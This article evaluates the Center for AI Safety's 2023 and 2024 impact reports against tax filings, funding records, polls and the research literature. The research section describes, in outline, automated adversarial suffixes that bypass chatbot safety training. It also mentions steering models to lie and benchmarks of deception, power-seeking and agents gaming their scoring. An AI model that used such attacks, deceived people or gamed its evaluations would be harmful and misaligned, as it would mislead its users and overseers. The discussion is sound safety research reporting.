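# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 and 2024 impact reports: what they claim and what outside evidence shows

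## The organisation, its two reports and its money, 2022 to 2024

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco whose stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from artificial intelligence. It uses the term to mean harms to whole societies, including human extinction. CAIS dates from 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of American charities, and its director is the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Because it has the tax status of a charity, donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the law limits how much lobbying it can do.

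CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research combines technical work, such as experiments that break chatbots' safeguards, with conceptual work, such as papers on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Field-building means bringing people into AI safety research and equipping those already there. CAIS runs courses, has hosted a fellowship for philosophers, and lends researchers time on a compute cluster, a set of linked graphics processors of the kind large AI models need. Advocacy covers public statements, advice to governments and support for legislation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) argues for doing all this at once because neither research nor regulation is enough alone, and both are needed quickly because nobody knows how fast AI will progress.

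A second organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, does most of the lobbying. It may lobby more freely than the charity, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) dates the fund's launch to 2024. Extracts in Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc* show that the fund filed a tax return for 2023 and had two employees by that December, so the 2024 launch, at an event in Washington in July, was a public one. The division matters to donors reading the 2024 report because its advocacy section is almost all about the Action Fund's work on bills and budgets, while the report ends with an appeal for tax-deductible gifts to the charity.

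### Two letters to supporters

CAIS published the two reports as special issues of its AI Safety Newsletter, number 28 at the end of 2023 and number 45 at the end of 2024. It also put a version of each on its website under the name "Impact Report". In June 2026 the website linked only to those two reports, with none for 2025. CAIS counted just over 7,500 subscribers to its two newsletters in 2023, and more than 24,000 to the AI Safety Newsletter alone a year later.

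Both reports open by thanking readers for their support and close with a donation link. In between, they list projects by type, most with one or two figures. Charities normally send out reports like these in December, and it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of an audit. But a reader deciding whether to give will not find CAIS's income, spending, reserves or fundraising target, or what extra money would buy. The only backer of CAIS's work named in either report is Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supported a competition with $250,000 in prizes.

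Most of the entries are outputs, things that CAIS produced or helped others to produce, such as 32 papers from users of the compute cluster by November 2023 or a workshop for twenty legal academics and policy people. CAIS also claims some outcomes, chiefly for its advocacy. An outcome is a change in the world that follows from an output, as when a government tests AI models differently because a new test exists. The counterfactual, what would have happened without CAIS, is much harder to establish. A researcher who gets free computing time from CAIS might otherwise have got it from a university, run a smaller experiment or dropped the project, and the value of the cluster depends on which of these would have happened.

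The 2023 report's one piece of evidence of that last kind is a survey in which 70% of the labs that responded said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster. The respondents were getting something valuable for free, and CAIS did not say how many there were. CAIS knew how to ask the question more rigorously. In July 2023 it had posted *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs*, along with a piece on the cost-effectiveness of student programmes. The letter to supporters five months later included none of that modelling.

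CAIS also described its 2023 work in its Form 990, the annual return that charities file with the tax authority, and this account differs in places from the newsletter's. The extracts reproduced in Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* match the newsletter on the cluster's 63 projects and roughly 200 users. The return gives higher figures for papers (36 against 32), students on the machine-learning safety course (291 against about 100), and legal scholars and policy researchers (25 against 20). Timing and scope probably explain much of this, because the newsletter's cluster figures stop in November, its student figure covers two online cohorts, and the return counts papers still under review. The survey result also differs, from 70% of responding labs in the newsletter to 70% of researchers in the return. These differences aren't alarming, but comparing the figures with later ones requires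 checking what CAIS was counting.

### Income and spending

CAIS's Form 990 returns also include the accounts missing from the newsletters. These are the totals for its first three years, with the surplus calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.66M | $0.82M | $5.84M |
| 2023 | $16.09M | $8.13M | $7.96M |
| 2024 | $10.24M | $7.16M | $3.08M |
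| All three | $32.99M | $16.11M | $16.88M |

CAIS's spending grew tenfold in 2023 and fell a little in 2024. It took in more than it spent in all three years, and almost twice as much in 2023. A charity may record a large grant as revenue when a funder awards it and spend the money over several years, which could explain the surpluses. Even with the 2023 surplus, CAIS told supporters that December that "Your tax-deductible donation makes our work possible".

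The 2023 return lists about $2.8 million in expenses (34% of the total) for the compute cluster and $1.2 million (15%) for the rest of field-building, so field-building accounted for roughly half of the spending. The remaining $4.1 million or so covered CAIS's own research, advocacy, management and fundraising. The two programme lines don't show how CAIS divided that remainder, or whether spending was split the same way in 2024, when the total fell by about a million dollars.

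CAIS started from nothing in 2022, so its surpluses should have brought its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) to about $16.9 million by the end of 2024. Its net assets were actually $11.6 million. These figures do not explain the difference of about $5.3 million, but the gap alone does not show that money disappeared.

Part XI of Form 990 has separate lines for changes in net assets that never pass through revenue or expenses. These include gains and losses on investments the charity still holds, corrections to earlier years' accounts, and other changes that the charity must explain in an attached schedule. The $5.3 million difference should appear on one or more of those lines, in one or more of the three returns, but the yearly totals don't show which. The difference is of the same order as the money CAIS received from its first big donor, the failed cryptocurrency exchange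 FTX, but that isn't evidence of a link, and the explanation may be routine.

### The FTX money

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX had paid CAIS at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, the year CAIS was founded. The amount comes from a motion that FTX's new management filed in a Delaware court on 25 October 2023, which Bloomberg Law reported in *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payment dates come from PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023).

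CAIS reported contributions of $6,658,500 for 2022 on its tax return. If it booked the FTX payments in that year, they made up about 98% of that total, and all other donors together gave less than $160,000. In that case CAIS began with essentially one donor, and because it spent only $816,760 in 2022, it still held most of FTX's money when FTX failed.

FTX's new management, under chief executive John J. Ray III, wanted to find out what had happened to various transfers out of the company, and asked the court for a subpoena to make CAIS hand over documents. CAIS had refused to provide an accounting voluntarily, according to the motion as quoted by PYMNTS. The two sides had spoken by phone on 22 August and exchanged emails in early October without result. The subpoena would only compel CAIS to provide information, but a bankruptcy estate would ordinarily want that information before deciding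 whether to try to recover the money.

How the request ended is unclear. *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post for affected charities, says the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and gave priority to recovering large ones, presumably including the $6.5 million. Another post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, reports that the American time limit for bringing new recovery claims has since run out. This makes a new claim against CAIS unlikely, but doesn't show whether CAIS had already settled or repaid anything.

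Another nonprofit's experience suggests why a donor would care. FTX's estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs discussion sites used by AI safety researchers. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that the suit made it very difficult for Lightcone to raise money until the parties settled, and that the settlement was expensive. CAIS may not have faced anything as serious. But its 2023 report, published two months after the motion, did not mention FTX, although the estate was asking about the money CAIS had started with.

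### Open Philanthropy arrives and leaves

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took FTX's place as a funder of CAIS. It recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its first award to CAIS was $5.16 million in November 2022, the month of FTX's bankruptcy (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). A grant of $1.43 million followed in February 2023, mainly for the philosophy fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* reports that this grant also paid for a workshop and for competition prizes at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. CAIS received a further $4.03 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*).

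In October 2023, the funder gave $1,866,559 in what it called an exit grant. An exit grant is a funder's last payment to an organisation, meant to give it time to find other money. The four awards, all made within twelve months, total $12.5 million.

CAIS depended heavily on this source too. Good Ventures paid it $9,185,729 in 2023, according to the tax data in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which is exactly the sum of the November 2022 and April 2023 awards for general support. The November money therefore seems to have arrived in 2023. This fits the 2022 return, which reported too little revenue to include both that money and the FTX payments. The two grants equal 57% of CAIS's 2023 revenue. If the other two grants were also recorded in that year's accounts, the share rises to 78%.

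Neither Open Philanthropy's announcement nor the dated copy, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, gives a reason for the exit. Both describe the grant only as about one year of operational support. The term "exit grant" would fit if Open Philanthropy thought less well of CAIS than before, had changed its own priorities, or judged that CAIS could now raise money elsewhere. The amount, $1.87 million, is also a little puzzling, because it would last about three months at CAIS's 2024 spending rate of $7.16 million a year. "Operational support" therefore presumably meant only some core part of the budget.

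CAIS sent out its 2023 report two months after the exit grant and did not mention the grant. Of everything missing from the newsletter, this was the most relevant to its request for donations. Some readers would have taken the departure of a large, well-informed funder as a warning, while others might have given more, because a charity about to lose the source of over half its income has an unusually good case for new donations.

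CAIS's revenue fell by 36% in 2024 but still exceeded its expenses by $3 million. Its net assets of $11.6 million at the end of that year would have covered about nineteen months of spending at the 2024 rate, although donors may have tied part of the money to particular projects. When CAIS sent supporters its second appeal, in December 2024, it had lost its main funder but had built up a comfortable reserve. Supporters could have learned both facts from public records, but the newsletter included neither.

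Only part of CAIS's 2024 revenue can be traced to named sources. Grantable lists $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation over 2023 and 2024 and, for 2024 alone, $361,000 from Georgetown University, $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and $216,000 from Vanguard Charitable. The OpenAI grant is only about 3% of the year's revenue, but it is relevant because CAIS publishes safety tests of AI models, including OpenAI's. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable pass on money from individual donors, whose names do not appear. Excluding Good Ventures, the grants Grantable lists total about $3.8 million across the two years, so at least $6.4 million of CAIS's 2024 revenue has no named source there. Such a gap is expected, because individuals who give directly do not file returns listing their grants.

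Open Philanthropy's exit may also not have been final. Impala lists Good Ventures among the foundations that gave to CAIS in 2025, together with Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The entry gives no amount or purpose. Compilers of tax data may date a grant by the return in which it appears, so this could be an older payment. Unless a grant page from either funder confirms it, the entry is only weak evidence that Good Ventures resumed its funding.

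### Advice written for donors

Donors who wanted an outside opinion of CAIS had little to go on. The most direct one is in the guide by Mowshowitz, who had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of work on AI risk. He listed CAIS and the Action Fund as a single entry and rated their funding need "High", his term for organisations that could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He left most of the fund's applicants out of the guide, so inclusion was itself a sign of approval. But he wrote that the process left "no way to do a serious investigation" of every promising applicant, and that he had relied on rules of thumb. He looked for people with good track records, especially in policy work, where he found it very hard to tell what was effective. His opinion of CAIS is informed and independent, but he had not tried to audit the claims in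 its reports.

Founders Pledge evaluates organisations more formally. Its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommended FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. CAIS was not on the list, but Founders Pledge was still evaluating other organisations at the time, so the omission doesn't show how it judged CAIS. If the reported 2025 grant is real, some money reached CAIS through Founders Pledge anyway.

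## The 2023 report: the extinction-risk statement and claims of research firsts

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made its largest claims for 2023 about the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which it published on 30 May. Its signatories agree that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". In December, CAIS told supporters that the statement had placed extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without losing credibility. It added that the statement had "significantly affected" the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK.

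### One sentence, many signatures

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* makes no recommendations. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a letter. In March, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone could share the worry and still reject the pause. According to its introduction, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others took them seriously.

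The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. More than 350 people had signed at the launch, according to Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023), and CAIS now counts over 700.

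The statement doesn't commit its signatories to do anything. That probably helped CAIS get rival companies onto one list, and it also makes the statement's effects hard to trace.

### What the leaders actually said

CAIS offered three proofs of influence, and the quotations are all essentially accurate. They support rather different conclusions.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, did respond directly. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he shared the statement online, commenting that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters he wanted to reassure people. But he had already discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and that they discussed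 risks including existential threats. All three signed the CAIS statement, so Sunak had heard the warning from its most powerful signatories six days before CAIS published it.

The White House quotation is much weaker evidence. A reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk. Rev's transcript (2023) shows that she did not answer. She said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that "in order to seize the opportunities it presents, we must first mitigate" its risk, the passage CAIS quoted. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a fact sheet from 4 May, contains almost exactly the same sentence, so Jean-Pierre was repeating a line the administration had written at least 26 days before the statement was published. She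 also called the statement a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the March letter, which Musk had signed.

Jean-Pierre's tone had changed, though. Two months earlier she had laughed when Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether everyone on Earth would die (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*). *2023*, a chronology on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the contrast between the two briefings as a striking sign of how quickly perceptions had moved. The contrast is better evidence for CAIS's Overton window claim than the sentence CAIS quoted, although the statement was only one of several events between the briefings. Fox News (2023) also reported that John Kirby, a national security spokesman, said the government took the risks "extremely seriously". When Biden spoke about AI on 1 June, he attributed the fear that it might overtake human thinking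 to scientists he had met in the Oval Office.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September, *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She used it to introduce a call for global rules and for an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She went on to praise the EU's AI Act, which dated from a 2021 proposal, but did not announce any change to it because of extinction risk.

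### From quotation to policy

Britain is the best place to look for an effect on policy. In March 2023 the government proposed a "pro-innovation" approach that left AI to existing regulators, and Hayward still described it as "keenly light touch" the day after the statement came out. A week later, on 7 June, Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that recent claims about existential risk "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, and mentioned the CAIS statement as part of the background. The government announced its plan for a global AI safety summit the same day.

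The timing fits CAIS's account. But Sunak's government had committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, before the statement, so the statement can't have caused the original funding decision. That taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests AI models. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify or moved the taskforce's attention toward extreme risks, and either would be an achievement.

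Sunak himself stayed cautious. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that when asked at London Tech Week in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he first mentioned jobs and misuse, then referred to risks that "some would call existential". In October he quoted the CAIS sentence in full, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), but described losing control of AI as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told the public not to lose sleep over it, according to *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'*, and announced the new institute in the same speech. Britain held a summit and set up the institute that year but passed no new AI safety law.

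### A crowded spring

The effect of the one-sentence statement is hard to isolate because so much else happened within about ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. The pause letter came out two weeks later and eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. Hinton left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the White House summoned AI company heads that same week. CAIS's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future, so at launch CAIS was presenting the statement as confirming an existing public mood. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would bring the risk "further into the overton window". This is more plausible than the year-end version because it allows that others had already begun to do so.

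Polls show little change in the public's fears and no sign of a lasting rise. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, the figure was 43%. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June (YouGov, 2025). The polls don't rule out a brief effect in the summer of 2023, or the possibility that concern would have fallen further without the statement.

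Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, came closest to measuring the statement's immediate effect. It surveyed 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June, days after the launch, and adjusted the results to represent the population. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It had also asked in April how much people worried about AI in daily life. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and a larger share said that other problems mattered more (Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*).

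So most Americans would endorse the statement when a pollster showed it to them, but few seem to have become more afraid because of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) were more critical in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They judged the statement the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, but found little strong evidence that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, and their paper argues for a different campaign strategy, so they have a stake in the result. Search volume is also a poor measure of the statement's effect, because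 CAIS aimed it largely at experts and officials, who can take an idea more seriously even if the public doesn't search for it.

More recent polls measure broader feelings about AI. In spring 2026, 54% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% that they felt concerned, but people can be concerned about AI because of jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction. Other researchers now use the statement's central claim as a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 89 attendees at a Harvard event on AI extinction in March 2026, the share who agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% after. Because the attendees chose to come, these results can't be generalized to the wider public.

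### The complaint about present harms

Many critics thought the statement drew attention to the wrong risks. Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on known harms, such as biased or error-prone systems, rather than speculative future ones. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies those harms, objected that the warning came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Some also suspected a commercial motive, since talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and could lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

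Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that regulators could deal with "urgent, ongoing harms" while also preparing for worse ones. The disagreement depends partly on whether concern for one risk reduces concern for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the US and UK, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. People who read dramatic warnings stayed just as alert to present problems. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that such warnings make people less concerned about present harms. But experiments on individual readers can't show how legislators would divide their limited time between these risks, or how newspapers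 would divide their limited space.

The critics' suspicion of the companies has held up better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS backed a new statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The press release, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that CAIS "joined" a coalition in signing, but six days later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the effort, and counted more than 1,000 signatories.

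Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the broad coalition included Nobel and Turing prizewinners as well as the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", a leading advocate of faster AI development. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The order of events is no better proof of CAIS's influence here than it was with Sunak in 2023.

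### Advice to governments

CAIS also wrote that it had been "one of the primary technical advisors" working with the British taskforce on the science track of the November 2023 summit. The taskforce's first progress report, published in September 2023, named CAIS among its partner organisations and gave it the job of connecting the taskforce with the wider scientific community. This is consistent with a large role in the summit but doesn't show how CAIS ranked among the advisers or what changed because of its advice.

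The $20 million fund at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic science outside medicine, is easier to confirm. The NSF opened the programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023 and had announced a first round of $10.9 million in grants by the end of October. Hendrycks wrote at the launch that it followed a year of negotiation. CAIS claimed only to have "helped initiate and advise" the fund, and the timing makes this credible. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, CAIS's main backers at the time, were the NSF's partners in the programme, so they have at least as good a claim to credit for the money.

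The rest of the list is hard to check. CAIS said it was advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and "the UK State Department". Britain has no State Department, so CAIS presumably meant the Foreign Office or another ministry. The error suggests that nobody checked the list very carefully.

### Did CAIS create a field?

CAIS claimed two research firsts. The bolder claim is about *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a July 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. CAIS told supporters that the paper "created the field of automatic adversarial attacks for LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots).

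Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and users had already found ways around the refusals by hand, for example by asking a chatbot to play a character. Zou and his colleagues automated the search with a program that looked for a string of text, often gibberish, that made a model likely to comply when the string was added to a request. One string could work for many different requests, which is what "universal" means in the title. Strings found on freely downloadable models also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Success rates reached 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% against Anthropic's Claude 2. The newsletter listed GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 together as models whose safeguards the work had bypassed, without indicating that success rates varied so widely.

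Automated attacks on language models predate the 2023 paper. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Eric Wallace and colleagues used an automated search to find short phrases that caused GPT-2 to produce racist text. Phrases found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one, so the transfer between models had a precedent too. Zou's team acknowledges that its method builds on AutoPrompt, an automated prompt search from 2020. But nobody had shown that such a search could reliably defeat the safety training of modern chatbots. A month before Zou's team published, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had tried existing automated attacks on these chatbots and found the attacks too weak, though they predicted that stronger ones would come. Zou's team supplied a stronger one, and a great deal of research followed. CAIS could fairly have said that the paper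 turned a small academic topic into a practical problem for AI companies.

CAIS also shared the work. Three of the four original authors were at Carnegie Mellon University, and only Wang was at CAIS.

The problem persisted after newer models replaced those in the experiment. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers including Carlini adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Companies have since added separate systems that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, which make attacks slower and more expensive but still possible.

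### Was it first to control honesty?

The Center for AI Safety also claimed that *Representation Engineering* (2023) was "the first paper controlling the internals of models" to make them lie or tell the truth. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of processing text. Zou, Hendrycks and their co-authors gave a model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to answer honestly and dishonestly, and compared the activations. The typical difference between the two sets gives a direction in the space of possible activations that roughly corresponds to honesty. Researchers can then measure how far a new response's activations lie along that direction, or shift them either way along it while the model writes. The technique improved accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

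This claim is wrong as a general statement about honesty. Four months earlier, in June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard had published *Inference-Time Intervention*. They too found directions associated with truthful answers and shifted a model's activations along them, which raised the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on the same test. Other researchers had used similar methods to steer the sentiment and topic of a model's text. The claim could be defended on the narrow ground that *Representation Engineering* also made models lie on demand, while the earlier paper aimed only at truthfulness, but most supporters reading the newsletter would not have guessed that the claim depended on this distinction.

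The paper's real contribution was to apply one approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and several other traits, and to give a scattered set of techniques a common name. The method has had mixed success since. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that writing a good prompt controlled a model's output better than any steering method tested, although simple ways of reading activations were good at detecting concepts. Steering is still useful where prompting doesn't work. In 2025 Anthropic used it in safety tests to suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, then checked whether the model behaved worse.

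### Two tests of behaviour

CAIS described its two benchmarks more carefully. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. MACHIAVELLI consists of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, in which an AI agent chooses what a character does next. The researchers had GPT-4 label the scenes for deception, harm, power-seeking and similar behaviour, after checking that its labels were more accurate than those of paid human workers. An agent trained only to earn points tended to behave worse than one choosing at random. Instructing a language model to act morally reduced the harm but usually lowered its score. However, the games are fiction, so a model that lies in a story about court intrigue may only be playing its part in the story.

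Ten people wrote the paper. Alexander Pan of the University of California, Berkeley, was first author and Hendrycks was last, the usual place in machine-learning papers for a senior researcher who supervised the work. Several others were affiliated with CAIS, so CAIS can reasonably call the paper largely its own work. Researchers now prefer to test agents on realistic tasks, in which the agents have files and software they could misuse. CAIS has moved in that direction too. In September 2026 it released CheatBench, which measures how often AI agents game the scoring of their tasks.

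DecodingTrust has a weaker connection to CAIS. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika were two of its nineteen authors, but the first author, Boxin Wang, and the senior author, Bo Li, were at the University of Illinois. The paper examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight angles, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading input. GPT-4 did better on ordinary tests but was easier to mislead with hostile instructions, apparently because it followed instructions more precisely. With the worst prompts, the probability of toxic output approached 100% for both models. CAIS's summary that GPT-4 was more vulnerable "than other models" overstates a comparison made mainly with GPT-3.5. The paper won an outstanding paper award in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. Both models it tested are long out of date, and its lasting use has been as a template for scoring newer ones.

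The newsletter listed all four papers as highlights of "our technical research" without naming a partner institution, so supporters could not have learned any of this from it. Collaboration is normal in machine learning, and CAIS may have contributed computing time or ideas that an author list doesn't show. Its more recent output varies just as much. Hendrycks alone wrote a 2026 essay on ethics, while the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of AI on freelance jobs, has 47 authors. If every institution involved counts a joint paper in full, a donor who adds up their annual reports will count the same research several times.

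## The compute cluster, courses and fellowships, 2023 to 2026

The four papers that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presented as its 2023 research highlights also appear on its list of work that used its compute cluster. The cluster was CAIS's most expensive field-building programme that year. CAIS measures the cluster's results in users, papers and citations, so they are easier to check than the results of its courses and fellowships.

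### How researchers get computing time

University researchers who want to experiment on large language models need many graphics processors (GPUs) at once, and most can't afford them. Steven Basart, who leads research and development at CAIS, called safety work "very cost prohibitive" in WEKA's case study *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024). Campuses also lack the space, power and specialist staff. Basart favors pooling the money in one shared installation so that each researcher doesn't have to spend millions on a separate one. WEKA sells CAIS its storage software and the case study is an advertisement, but this part is hardly controversial.

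CAIS opened the cluster in February 2023. It rents the machines through Oracle's cloud service and lends them out for free. The 2023 tax return lists 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a chip introduced in 2020. According to CAIS's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and a fast network connects the machines. The network is important because the largest models don't fit on one chip, and chips that share a model have to exchange data constantly.

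Anyone could apply, but CAIS wrote on the form that the offer was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited. Students and junior researchers get access through the head of their lab, who must contact an administrator (the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*). The research should concern the safety of machine-learning systems, though CAIS would consider other topics if applicants could justify them.

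Once admitted, users submit their experiments to a queue managed by a program called Slurm. The Center for AI Safety's *Running jobs* explains that a job's priority depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much computing the user's group has already used compared with other groups. A lab that has just run a huge experiment therefore falls behind one that has used little. Requesting more GPUs than a job needs also lowers a group's priority faster. Because users don't pay, waiting time rations access to the cluster, as prices would in a commercial service. The system shares the machines fairly between groups, but it doesn't rank experiments by their importance to safety, so CAIS has to judge that when it admits a lab.

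### What $2.8 million bought

Dividing the cluster's $2.8 million cost for 2023 by its users, projects, papers and available computing time gives a rough price for each.

| Unit | Number in 2023 | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| User | about 200 | $14,000 |
| Project | 63 | $44,400 |
| Paper (newsletter) | 32 | $87,500 |
| Paper (tax return) | 36 | $77,800 |
| Available GPU-hour | 2.05 million | $1.36 |

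A GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour. The figure in the table holds if all 256 GPUs were available 24 hours a day from 1 February to 31 December (334 days). If the cluster opened at the end of February, the cost per GPU-hour rises to about $1.49.

Either price is low. *NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, a review of the market around the end of 2023 by the cloud-computing company Shadeform, lists hourly prices of $2.20 to $2.60 for single A100s from three mid-priced providers. At those rates, 2.05 million GPU-hours would have cost between $4.5 million and $5.3 million. Part of CAIS's saving is a bulk discount, since a customer who commits to hundreds of GPUs for months should pay less per hour than someone who rents one for an afternoon.

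But a researcher who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used, while CAIS presumably paid for idle ones too. At a market price of $2.20, the cluster was cheaper only if its GPUs were busy more than 62% of the time. At $2.60, the threshold is 52%. CAIS has not published its utilisation for 2023. The later web version of WEKA's case study describes GPUs "sitting idle, starved for data" because the old storage system was too slow. CAIS had replaced that system by spring 2024, so some of the idle time probably fell in the first year. Utilisation above 62% is still quite plausible, because the queue was busy.

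The number of GPUs running is also in some doubt. CAIS's tax return lists 256 for 2023, but WEKA's 2024 case study mentions "an initial 10-node cluster", which would mean 80 GPUs, since Oracle's A100 machines hold eight each. If CAIS had only 80 all year, each would have cost $4.37 an hour, and the cluster would look like poor value. Given the tax return's figure, the phrase more likely describes the first stage of the storage installation, which the web version calls a "small WEKA cluster".

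The costs per paper are harder to interpret. The $2.8 million probably covers the cluster's support staff, because programme expenses on a tax return normally include the wages of people who work on the programme. It leaves out CAIS's general management and the researchers' salaries. Universities and other funders paid those salaries, which may well have exceeded the computing costs, so $87,500 is only CAIS's contribution to an average paper. The first-year figure is probably too high as a guide to later years, because many experiments from 2023 would not have been published by November.

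Later figures support this. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported about 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime, including 77 new papers in 2024. The two newsletters don't show whether the cluster cost the same in 2024 as in 2023. If it did, the average cost falls to about $51,000 per paper.

WEKA claims that the number of researchers grew more than sixfold, from 30 to over 200, but this may overstate the growth by comparing an average with a total. The 30 is the average number of people using the cluster at any given time. WEKA treats the 200 as an average too, but it matches the total number CAIS had admitted by November 2023, and Basart describes the 200 simply as users.

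### The papers behind the count

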